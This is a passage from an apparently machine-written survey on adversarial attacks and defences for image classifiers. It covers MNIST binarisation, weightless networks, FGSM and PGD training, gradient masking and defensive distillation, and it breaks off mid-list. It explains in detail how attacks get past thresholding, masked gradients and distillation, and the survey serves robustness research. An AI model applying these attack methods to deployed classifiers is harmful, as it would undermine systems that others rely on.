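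Labels can also change within the budget on photographs, and at smaller budgets than on digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures, and another case in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is well below 25/255, but some defences aim to withstand changes of 32/255, which allow an attacker to blend one class into another.

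## Thresholding the input as a defence

Training on PGD images led the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues to apply something close to a cut-off to every pixel. A defender can get a similar effect with less computation by binarising each picture before it reaches the classifier, setting pixels at or above a cut-off T to 1 and the rest to 0. The defender also trains the classifier on binarised pictures.

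Suppose the threshold T is 0.5, and an attacker lightens a background pixel from 0 to 0.3 and darkens a stroke pixel from 1 to 0.7. Binarisation turns them back into 0 and 1, so the attack has no effect. A change affects the classifier's input only if it moves a pixel across the threshold. The binarised pixel then flips between 0 and 1, even if the attacker changed the original by only 0.01.

### Exposed pixels

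The defence therefore depends on how many pixels lie close to the cut-off. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, define the threshold exposure of a picture as the number of pixel cut-offs that lie within ε of the picture's values. With one cut-off per pixel, this is

H = the number of pixels i for which |xᵢ − T| ≤ ε

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can change at most H pixels of the binarised picture. If H is zero, every picture within the budget becomes the same binary picture, so the classifier must give them all the same label. This holds for any classifier placed after the binarisation, but the label may still be wrong.

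The table shows the exposure of a picture with the pixels (0, 0.45, 0.55, 0.95) when T = 0.5.

| Pixel | Distance from T | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | safe | safe | exposed |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | safe | safe | exposed |
| Exposure H | | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't help the attacker here, but a budget of 0.5 is enough to bring every pixel to the threshold. The count can slightly overstate how many pixels the attacker can flip, because a white pixel darkened from 1 to exactly 0.5 still becomes 1.

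With two exposed pixels, the attacker can produce at most four binary pictures, and a defender can run the classifier on all of them. With H exposed pixels there are up to 2^H pictures, so this check soon becomes infeasible as H grows.

When T = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the exposed pixels are those between 0.2 and 0.8. An average MNIST digit has about 47 of them, based on the brightness figures of Tramèr and colleagues in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, and these can produce 140 trillion binary pictures. Other measurements roughly agree. Coutinho and colleagues find 2.9% of pixels, or about 23, within 0.15 of the cut-off, and doubling that distance to 0.3 should give about 45. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, put about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, which would expose about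 59.

At a budget of 0.3, binarisation completely protects about 94% of the pixels in an average digit, but hardly any digits are likely to have every pixel protected.

For the remaining pixels, thresholding can be worse than no defence. One example is a linear classifier with weights (−1, −0.5, 0.5, 1) and a bias of −0.8, where a positive score means the right label. The table gives the smallest L-infinity budget that changes the label of each of two pictures.

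| Picture | Without binarisation | With binarisation at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.45, 0.55, 0.95) | 0.07 | just over 0.05 |

The black and white picture scores 0.7, and a sign step lowers the score by 3ε, so without binarisation the label flips at ε = 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Binarisation keeps the score unchanged until ε reaches 0.5. The picture with grey pixels becomes the same binary picture, but an attacker who lightens its second pixel and darkens its third by 0.06 changes the classifier's input to (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores −0.3. Without binarisation, a change of 0.06 per pixel would have left the score just above zero.

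### Cut-offs that training found by itself

Mądry and colleagues discovered the cut-offs by inspecting the parameters of their networks. They compared an ordinary network with two PGD-trained ones that differed only in their random starting weights. The first layer has 32 filters, but the PGD-trained networks used only three of them, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter ignores a pixel's neighbours and computes

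max(0, αx − β)

for constants α and β. The result is 0 for any pixel darker than β/α, so an attacker with a budget of ε cannot affect a pixel darker than β/α − ε through this filter. Above the cut-off the output rises with the pixel's brightness, so the filter is a ramp and not a full binarisation.

The later layers had also adapted. In the second layer, only the weights connected to those three filters mattered. The last layer favoured some digits regardless of the picture, in much the same way in both networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some classes are especially easy to attack, and that the networks had learned to predict them less readily.

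Both networks learned cut-offs even though the training procedure did not require them. This is good evidence that cut-offs help against L-infinity attacks on MNIST, but they were not enough on their own. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand and trained it without attacked images, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test digit.

### Why binary pictures are easier to defend

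*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a theory of why cut-offs help. In its model, every pixel is either −1 or 1, and there are two classes. Each class has an ideal picture, and one is the negative of the other. Each pixel of an example independently matches the ideal picture of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is small. One pixel gives little information about the class, but a linear classifier that adds up many pixels can be very accurate.

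The classifier is also easy to attack. With 784 pixels and τ = 0.1, a typical example matches its ideal picture on 470 pixels and differs on 314, a margin of about 157. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.2 in the harmful direction cancels this margin, because 0.2 × 784 is also about 157. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, this is a budget of only 0.1. If a cut-off at zero first turns every value back into −1 or 1, changes smaller than 1 have no effect, so the classifier withstands any budget below 0.5 on the usual scale.

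The cut-off also reduces the amount of training data needed. Schmidt and colleagues choose τ so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error on unattacked pictures. With the cut-off, that one example also keeps the error under attack to at most 1%. Without it, a linear classifier needs a number of examples that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of pixels, even for attacks weak enough that some linear classifier could withstand them. In a second model, where the pixel values of each class follow bell curves, every learning method needs this extra data. The advantage therefore comes from the pictures being binary, and the first model is the best case for a cut-off because it has no grey pixels.

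Schmidt and colleagues then tested the idea on MNIST. They replaced the first layer of a small convolutional network with two fixed filters, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)), and trained it on random subsets of different sizes. With the filters, the network needed far fewer training digits to reach a given accuracy under PGD. At a budget of 0.1, ordinary training with the fixed filters nearly matched the best results then available. On CIFAR-10, cut-off filters made no significant difference.

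These filters protect the background better than the ink. At ε = 0.1, a black pixel gives the outputs (0, 0), and no change within the budget alters them. A white pixel gives (0.9, 0.1), which the attacker can reduce to (0.8, 0). Since 81% of the pixels in the MNIST test set are exactly 0, according to Coutinho and colleagues, protecting the background alone removes most of what an attacker could use. The network could have learned these filters by itself, but the fixed layer supplied a fact about the pictures that would otherwise have taken more data to learn.

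### Binarisation compared with adversarial training

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that attacks often changed background pixels and that undoing those changes restored the right label. They found that binarisation alone raised an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 74.64%. Combining binarisation with adversarial training gave 90% accuracy under attack and took a fourteenth as long to train as adversarial training alone. At a budget of 0.35, the combination was 87.13% accurate, compared with 34.88% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

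This seems to conflict with the failure of the hand-built network. The difference may be partly because the filters in that network were ramps, which pass on every change to a pixel above the cut-off. The choice of attacks also matters, because a hard cut-off gives the attacker a gradient of zero, which can make the defence look strong when the attack is weak.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) made the broadest comparison in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They ran many attacks, including several that need only the classifier's predicted labels, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each digit. The classifiers they compared included an ordinary convolutional network trained and tested on binarised digits, their own classifier ABS, which MNIST-C later included, and a version of ABS that binarises the picture first. The table gives accuracy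 under all attacks combined and the median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% / 0.08 | 8% / 1.1 | 19% / 9 |
| Binarised | 98.5% | 64% / 0.34 | 3% / 0.9 | 38% / 11 |
| PGD-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 88% / 0.34 | 35% / 1.4 | 0% / 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% / 0.23 | 80% / 2.3 | 78% / 22 |
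| ABS, binarised | 99.0% | 77% / 0.44 | 39% / 1.3 | 82% / 36 |

Schott and colleagues conclude that the PGD-trained network does not do much better than simple binarisation. The median L-infinity distances support this, since both are 0.34. But at a budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network is 24 points more accurate. Its accuracy drops sharply just above that budget, while the binarised network's falls more gradually, so which one is better depends on the budget. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured the binarised ABS over the PGD-trained network.

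Tramèr and colleagues also report that binarising the input gives similarly robust MNIST models without adversarial training. They suggest this may explain why white-box robustness has been hard to extend from MNIST to tasks such as ImageNet, where no such simple cleaning step exists.

The binarised version of ABS was more accurate than the non-binarised version under the L-infinity limit (77% compared with 8%) but less accurate under the L2 limit (39% compared with 80%). The binarised version also has an extra factor tuned for each class, so binarisation may not account for all of the difference.

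### Ways past the cut-off

The exposed pixels in a digit lie mostly along the edges of its strokes, where ink fades into background. An attacker can use them to thicken a stroke in one place and thin it in another, or to close a small gap. With a budget of 0.3, such changes reduce the binarised network's accuracy to 64%, even though the attacker cannot push most pixels across the threshold.

Grey pixels are even easier to exploit under an L2 limit. If 47 exposed pixels are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, their average squared distance from the cut-off is 0.03, so moving them all to the cut-off requires an L2 perturbation of √(47 × 0.03), or about 1.2. An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.5 can therefore change every pixel that is exposed at an L-infinity limit of 0.3. Alternatively, the attacker can move nine black pixels to the cut-off, a distance of 0.5 each, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. After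 a successful attack on a binarised network, Schott and colleagues return each altered pixel either to its original value or to exactly 0.5, the cut-off, which shrinks the perturbation without affecting the label. Under the L2 limit, the binarised network's accuracy was 3%, lower than the ordinary network's.

A change from black to white crosses any cut-off, so binarisation does not directly defend against attacks that alter a few pixels completely. Changing at most 12 pixels fooled the binarised network on 62% of the digits. The PGD-trained network did worse than the ordinary one under this limit, and half of the digits needed no more than four changed pixels. As on CIFAR-10, training against small changes to many pixels gave no protection against large changes to a few. A small rotation also gets past any cut-off, because it turns some pixels from black to white.

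These weaknesses are easy to miss with gradient attacks alone. Among the L2 attacks that used the PGD-trained network's exact gradients, the strongest needed a median perturbation of 4.8. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, needed only 1.4.

A brightness shift moves many pixels across the cut-off in the same direction. Adding b to every pixel and then binarising at T gives the same result as binarising the original at T − b. With T = 0.5, brightening by 0.3 is the same as lowering the cut-off to 0.2, which turns roughly half of the 47 exposed pixels white and thickens the strokes slightly. At a shift of 0.5, the entire background reaches the cut-off and the classifier receives a blank white picture, although a person can still read the digit as white on mid-grey. Reducing the contrast by more than half puts all the ink below 0.5, so the binarised picture is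 completely black. Lifting the background past a cut-off is probably also why the PGD-trained networks did so badly in the MNIST-C brightness test.

The cut-off, T, determines how large a change the defence can withstand. A black pixel is safe from changes smaller than T, and a white pixel from changes smaller than 1 − T, so 0.5 is the best choice if both matter equally. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, used a lower cut-off, in a denoiser that turned pixels above 30% of full brightness white and the others black. Against FGSM images with a budget of 0.1, the denoiser raised a network's accuracy from 23% to 91%. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 5%, which is worse than guessing. Goel explains that more of the background now passed the filter and came out fully white. This fits the arithmetic, because a change of 0.3 is just enough to bring a black pixel to the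 cut-off, so the share of pixels the attack can flip rises from a few per cent to more than 80%.

No defence works at a budget of 0.5, including thresholding at the best cut-off. On a purely black and white picture, binarisation at 0.5 therefore achieves the largest L-infinity robustness possible for any classifier. On MNIST, two things limit it in practice: some pixels are grey, and people may read some digits differently before the budget reaches 0.5.

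### Comparing labels before and after

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, uses the same operation to detect attacks. The classifier processes each picture twice, once unchanged and once with fewer brightness levels. If the two sets of output probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount, the defence rejects the picture as an attack. On MNIST, the defence can reduce each pixel to one bit, which is binarisation.

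The linear classifier from earlier shows how this works and how it fails. An attack with a budget of 0.25 on the picture (0, 0, 1, 1) lowers the unbinarised score from 0.7 to −0.05, which gives the wrong label. Binarisation undoes the attack and gives the right label, and the disagreement between the two labels reveals the attack. But an attack with a budget of 0.07 on the picture with grey pixels makes the unbinarised score −0.01 and the binarised score −0.3. Both scores give the same wrong label, so a defence that compares labels would accept the picture.

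An attacker who knows about the comparison can deliberately search for a perturbation that fools the classifier on both versions and keeps the two outputs close together. Within months of the proposal, He, Wei and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks of this kind defeat feature squeezing with small perturbations. Mądry and colleagues objected more generally that it is unclear what detectors and similar defences guarantee.

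### Networks that store bits instead of weights

In the defences so far, the cut-off is an addition to a classifier that could also work without it. Weightless neural networks, the subject of the study by Coutinho and colleagues, cannot work without one, because they store patterns of bits instead of numerical weights. The standard design, WiSARD, works as follows:

1. Turn each pixel into one or more bits by comparing it with fixed cut-offs.
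2. Divide the bits into groups, called tuples, according to a fixed random assignment.
3. In training, record the pattern that each tuple shows, in a memory that belongs to the picture's class.
4. To classify a new picture, count for each class how many tuples show a pattern already in its memory. This count is the class's response.
5. Return the class with the largest response.

The tuples allow a guarantee that covers some pictures with exposed pixels. Let the margin be the response of the winning class minus that of its closest rival, and let q be the number of tuples that contain at least one exposed bit. Changing a tuple can lower the winner's response by at most 1 and raise the rival's by at most 1. The label therefore cannot change within the budget if

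margin > 2q

If the winning class has a response of 30 and the next-highest class has 18, the margin is 12. The label is guaranteed not to change if the attacker can alter at most five tuples, but the guarantee no longer applies at six because the two classes could tie.

On MNIST the guarantee probably covers few digits at the budgets Coutinho and colleagues tested. Their main network has 50 tuples of 48 bits for each class. With one cut-off per pixel and a budget of 0.15, 2.9% of the bits are exposed. If the exposed bits are scattered randomly, a tuple avoids all of them with probability 0.971⁴⁸, or about 0.24, so about 38 of the 50 tuples contain at least one. The margin would have to be above twice that number, or 76, but no response can exceed 50. A smaller budget or shorter tuples would help. The guarantee also applies only to standard WiSARD, because variants that compress their memories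 by hashing can mistake one pattern for another.

Most of these networks use several cut-offs per pixel, which is called a thermometer encoding. With cut-offs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1110, because it passes the first three. A linear encoding spaces the cut-offs evenly. A Gaussian encoding uses each pixel's average and spread in the training data to concentrate the cut-offs where its values are most common. For a pixel with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the four cut-offs run from 0.758 to 0.842. Raising that pixel from 0.75 to 0.85 changes its code from 0000 to 1111.

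The choice of encoding greatly affected BTHOWeN, one of the variants with hashed memories. Coutinho and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 0.1 at each pixel, without trying to find a harmful direction.

| BTHOWeN encoding | Clean accuracy | Random changes of 0.1 | Random L2 noise of length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 95.20% | 10.12% | 13.14% |
| Linear | 94.16% | 94.33% | 91.88% |

Both versions used six cut-offs per pixel and differed only in where these lay. In a separate measurement on 100 digits, random changes of 0.1 flipped an average of 613 of the 4,704 bits with the Gaussian encoding and 52 with the linear one. The Gaussian encoding gained one point of clean accuracy but fell to chance under noise that an ordinary MNIST network would be expected to tolerate. Turning pixels into bits gives no protection if the cut-offs lie close to the usual pixel values.

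Coutinho and colleagues varied the number of cut-offs in standard WiSARD with a linear encoding and kept the rest of the design fixed. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. They then attacked the network in two ways.

The first attack used simulated annealing, a form of random search. Each step moves a random pixel just past one of its neighbouring cut-offs, within an L2 budget of 3. The search always keeps a change that reduces the network's margin relative to the total response of all classes. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps other changes too, with a probability that falls as the attack proceeds. The attacker needs the network's responses but not its gradients.

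The other was a transfer attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.15. Its substitute was an ordinary neural network trained to imitate WiSARD's responses. FGSM, PGD and two other iterated attacks fooled the substitute on 89% to 95% of the digits that WiSARD had classified correctly. The last column of the table shows the share of those successes that also fooled WiSARD, for whichever of the four attacks transferred best.

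| Cut-offs per pixel | Pixels exposed at 0.15 | Annealing success | Best transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 60.2% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 74.9% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 89.6% | 31.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 94.8% | 39.7% |

The annealing rates cover the digits among the first 200 that the network originally classified correctly. Both attacks succeeded more often as the number of cut-offs increased. The lowest of b evenly spaced cut-offs is at 1/(b + 1), so a black pixel has to change by 0.5 to reach it when there is one cut-off but only 0.143 when there are six. With an L2 budget of 3, the attacker can bring 36 black pixels to the lowest cut-off when there is one and 441 when there are six. The additional cut-offs raised clean accuracy by at most half a point, which is too little to justify them where attacks are a concern.

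Exposure predicts the direction of the trend better than its size. At a budget of 0.15, exposure jumps from 10.3% with four cut-offs to 100% with six, because only with six can an attack push black pixels across a cut-off. The transfer rate of FGSM tripled from 7.1% to 21.2% between two and four cut-offs, but rose only to 23.6% with six. Exposure counts the pixels that could change, and a particular attack may change few of them or change them in harmless ways.

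WiSARD with a single cut-off was far from robust. Annealing fooled it on 60% of the digits, though with twice the L2 budget that Schott and colleagues used. The low transfer rates make WiSARD look more robust than it is, partly because the substitute is smooth and its gradients contain little information about where the cut-offs lie. Tests with random noise overstate its robustness even more. With four cut-offs, random L2 noise of length 3 lowered accuracy only from 94.80% to 93.84%, while annealing with the same budget succeeded on nearly 90% of the digits.

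The success rates for annealing may understate how many digits such a search could fool. The search starts at a temperature of 10 and multiplies it by 0.999 at each of up to 5,000 steps. A bad step that increases the relative margin by 0.04, which is large for a change to one tuple, still has a 95% chance of acceptance halfway through and a 55% chance at the end. The search is close to a random walk across the cut-offs for most of its run, and it might fool more digits if it rejected more of the bad steps.

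Coutinho and colleagues propose training on attacks that aim at the cut-offs, and placing the cut-offs away from values that occur in the training data. They have not yet tested either defence. On MNIST, a single cut-off at 0.5 already avoids the training values fairly well, but no cut-off could do so on photographs, because they contain many intermediate greys.

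## Defences that hide the gradient or train on weak perturbations

Binarisation changes the picture before the classifier receives it. A defender can instead change how the classifier is trained. The simplest way is to add random noise to the training pictures, in the hope that the classifier will also withstand an attack of the same size as the noise.

### Training on noise

Suppose each pixel changes by a random amount ηᵢ that averages zero. The score of a linear classifier then changes by

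w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ

which also averages zero, whatever the weights are. A sign step of size ε lowers the same score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the largest drop that the budget permits. If the noise is symmetric, it raises the score as often as it lowers it, so about half of the noisy training pictures are easier to classify than the originals.

In the four-pixel example from the section on FGSM, only one of the sixteen ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.1 flipped the label. Noise that chose each direction at random would produce that pattern in one picture out of sixteen on average. With 784 pixels there are about 10²³⁶ patterns, so training on such noise would almost never include the worst one.

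*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports two experiments in which training on random noise gave little or no protection against FGSM. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained one maxout network on MNIST digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. Their error rates on FGSM images were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Both networks assigned their wrong answers an average probability above 97%.

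### Training on FGSM images

The same researchers then replaced the noise with FGSM perturbations, which they recomputed throughout training so that they always fitted the current network. The training loss gave equal weight to the clean picture and the attacked one:

0.5 · L(x, y) + 0.5 · L(x + ε · sign(g), y)

This is sound for logistic regression, because the sign step is the worst perturbation within the budget. The classifier can keep the loss on attacked pictures low only by giving the true class a score well above ε times the L1 norm of the weights.

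Training the maxout network on FGSM images lowered its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly lowered the error rate on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in a first version of the network.

The 17.9% error rate is misleading as a measure of robustness because the test used the attack that the network had trained on. FGSM tries one altered picture per digit, and the network may have learned only to classify that one correctly. The 2014 results already hinted at a problem, since FGSM images computed on an ordinary network gave the trained one an error rate of 19.6%. An attacker therefore did slightly better without the trained network's gradients than with them.

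Mądry and colleagues later trained MNIST networks on FGSM images with a budget of 0.3 and found no robustness against PGD. The networks had overfitted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces. This problem may not arise at small budgets, where the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD.

### How training can bend the loss

A one-pixel example shows how a network can do well on FGSM images and still be easy to fool. The pixel starts at 0.5 and the budget is 0.3. The loss takes the following values and is linear between them.

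| Pixel value | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

At a pixel value of 0.5, the loss rises as the pixel gets lighter, so FGSM moves the pixel to 0.8, where the loss is 0.05, lower than before the attack. Darkening the pixel to 0.2 would have raised the loss to 2 and cut the probability of the true label to about 0.14. Training on clean and FGSM images covers only the values 0.5 and 0.8, where the loss is already low, so it does nothing to lower the loss at 0.2.

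PGD also fails if it starts from the original picture. With steps of 0.01, it climbs to 0.52 and stays near there. A random start within the budget is below 0.48 nearly half the time, and PGD reaches 0.2 from any of those points.

Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this happens in real networks. They describe two kinds of solution to training on images perturbed by a single gradient step. In one, no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much. In the other, harmful perturbations exist, but the loss curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient step misses them.

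They examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step ImageNet attacks with a budget of 16/256. A single step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its loss had not become flat.

The trained network looked almost fully protected against the one-step attack, with an error rate of 26.6% compared with 22.0% on clean photographs. The error rate was 36.3% with perturbations transferred from Inception v4, and 64.8% when the attack first moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget and then used the other half for a gradient step. Two gradient steps without the random move produced an error rate of 58.3%, so near the original picture a random direction was more useful to the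 attacker than the gradient.

Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. The training therefore made the attack produce weaker perturbations, as well as making the network more resistant to them.

The pattern was similar on MNIST. The table gives error rates for networks trained on FGSM images with a budget of 0.3. The last column gives the error rates on the most damaging FGSM images computed on a separate, undefended network.

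| Network | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, convolutional, random pixels dropped in training | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without dropped pixels | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional, other units | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D, fully connected | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Network B is the exception. Dropping a fifth of the input pixels at random during training probably made the FGSM perturbations more varied, so the network could not adapt to a narrow set of them. It made more errors under FGSM than the same network trained without dropped pixels, but far fewer under the attack with a random step, so a test with FGSM alone would have ranked the weaker defence higher.

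Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained network A this way and got over 90% accuracy on images from the same attack but 18.0% on images from 20-step PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) had more success in *Fast is better than free*. They started each one-step attack from a uniformly random point within the budget and tuned the step size, and the resulting networks withstood PGD about as well as networks trained on PGD images. But accuracy under PGD sometimes rose for many passes through the data and then dropped to almost zero within a single pass, while accuracy under the one-step attack stayed high. They called this catastrophic overfitting and avoided it by checking accuracy under PGD during training and stopping in time.

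Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the collapse still happens with a random start, but only at larger budgets. When it happens, the loss becomes strongly curved within the budget, so the gradient at the original picture points in a very different direction from the gradient at a random point nearby. They added a penalty for this difference in direction, which prevented the collapse at the budgets they tested.

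Another remedy, which Tramèr and colleagues call ensemble adversarial training, is to compute some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks. Changes in the trained network's own loss surface cannot weaken those perturbations. For a larger ImageNet network, this method lowered the error rate under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. It did little against an attacker with access to the network's own gradients, who could still use the random step or take several steps.

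### Training against the worst perturbation found

Mądry and colleagues start from a statement of what a robust classifier should achieve. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the goal is to

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

The defender chooses parameters that minimize (the outer minimum) the largest loss an attacker can cause (the inner maximum). Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the parameters, and adjusts the parameters to lower that loss.

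Danskin's theorem justifies treating the attacked pictures as fixed in that last step if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network under PGD, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

Training on PGD images is slow, because 40 steps of PGD take 40 gradient computations for every update of the parameters. It also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks this way, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate on clean images.

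The results show little sign of the gradient masking that FGSM training causes, at least in the L-infinity norm. On MNIST, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 89.3% when it used the network's own gradients, and to 95.7% when it used those of an independently trained copy. On CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% and 64.2%, respectively. The attack was stronger with the network's own gradients on both datasets, as it should be when those gradients are informative.

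If training could compute the inner maximum exactly and make it small for a given picture, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on that picture. PGD finds only a lower bound on the maximum, so training with it doesn't prove that the network is robust. Any robustness the network has applies to the chosen norm and budget. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees, the network of Mądry and colleagues still classified over 95% of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 65% when they then ran an iterated L-infinity attack on the rotated digits. Flipping five random pixels as well brought accuracy below 50%.

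### When the gradient is zero

Binarising an image with a hard cut-off masks the gradient without any training. The output is 0 below the cut-off and 1 above it, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where it does not exist. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive operations, so the input gradient of the whole classifier is also zero.

The linear classifier from the previous section had weights (−1, −0.5, 0.5, 1) and a bias of −0.8, and binarised its input at 0.5. It turns the picture (0, 0.45, 0.55, 0.95) into (0, 0, 1, 1). This scores 0.7, and a positive score is correct. The gradient is zero, so FGSM leaves the picture unchanged at any budget, as does PGD if it starts from the original picture. An experimenter who ran only these attacks would count the picture as perfectly robust, even though changing pixels by 0.07 is enough to flip its label.

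Three checks can reveal this. The first is to replace the useless gradient with the gradient of a smooth function that behaves similarly. The experimenter uses the real cut-off to compute the classifier's output, but computes the gradient as if the cut-off left every pixel unchanged. In the example, the gradient then has the signs (+, +, −, −), and a step of 0.07 produces the picture (0.07, 0.52, 0.48, 0.88). The real cut-off turns this into (0, 1, 0, 1), which scores −0.3, and the label flips.

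In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this method for any operation without a useful derivative. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. They found that using the smooth function to compute the output as well as the gradient often made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attack then targets a different classifier from the one being tested.

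The second check is whether an attack transfers from a substitute without the cut-off. The substitute has ordinary gradients, and an attacked picture that fools it may also fool the defended classifier. Here, a substitute with the same weights leads to the same attacked picture. In a real test the weights would differ, so a failed transfer is only weak evidence of robustness.

The third check is a gradient-free search. In this example, the search can move every pixel up or down by 0.07 at random. One pattern in four lightens the second pixel and darkens the third, which flips the label. Slightly changing one pixel at a time would not help, because no score would change. A real picture may need a far longer search. The Threshold Attack and Square Attack described earlier can be used for this check because they need only the classifier's scores.

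A defence's measured error rate can depend heavily on the attacks used to test it. Tramèr and colleagues binarised the input of an ordinary MNIST network and measured an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterated white-box attack with a budget of 0.3. Schott and colleagues measured an error rate of 36% on their own binarised network when they combined many attacks at the same budget, including some that needed only the predicted labels. The two networks differ, so gradient masking may not explain the whole gap.

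### Defensive distillation

A network can also have gradients that exist in theory but are too small for a computer to store. This happened in defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. The defence works as follows:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to each training picture.
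3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

The idea was that the recorded probabilities contain more information than plain labels and would reduce overfitting. In the original tests on MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner found that the defence had mostly disabled the attacks. The second network learns logits about T times as large as usual, to make up for the division. In their experiment, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Logits that large make the network so confident that 32-bit arithmetic almost always rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. The DLR loss was later designed to avoid this problem.

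Their own attacks compute the loss from differences between logits, which stay large. They produced the chosen wrong label for every picture tested on the distilled networks, under all three norms. For a random target on MNIST, the average L2 perturbation was 2.2 on the distilled network and 1.76 on the ordinary one, so distillation made the attacker's task only slightly harder. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the size of the perturbation was practically unrelated to the temperature.

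Carlini and Wagner also defeated the defence by transfer. They computed pictures that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin, and these fooled the distilled network as well. Nearly every picture transferred when the margin between the logits was about 40, twice the margin needed for transfer between two ordinary networks.

Dividing the logits by T again should restore the gradients, but FGSM still failed on distilled networks after this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. An experimenter who tried only FGSM with the correction might have concluded that the defence worked.

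### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, which arose in three ways:

- Some defences used operations with no derivative or with numerically unstable ones. The smooth stand-in overcomes these.
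- Some changed the picture or the network at random for each input, so a gradient from one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws gives the attacker a usable direction.
- Some ran the picture through many rounds of computation before classifying it, and the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control along the way. The attacker can avoid this by searching directly among the pictures that such a process would leave unchanged.

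One of the seven was a thermometer encoding of the pixels, the same idea as the multiple cut-offs in weightless networks. The adapted attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Three other defences fell to 0%, and two more fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, and Athalye and colleagues count it as only partly broken. Some of these defences were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but the figures are for the defences without it.

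The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, had the best result on that dataset. It was 47% accurate at the same budget, close to the figure they had published.

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make an experimenter suspicious:

- One-step attacks do more damage than iterated ones.
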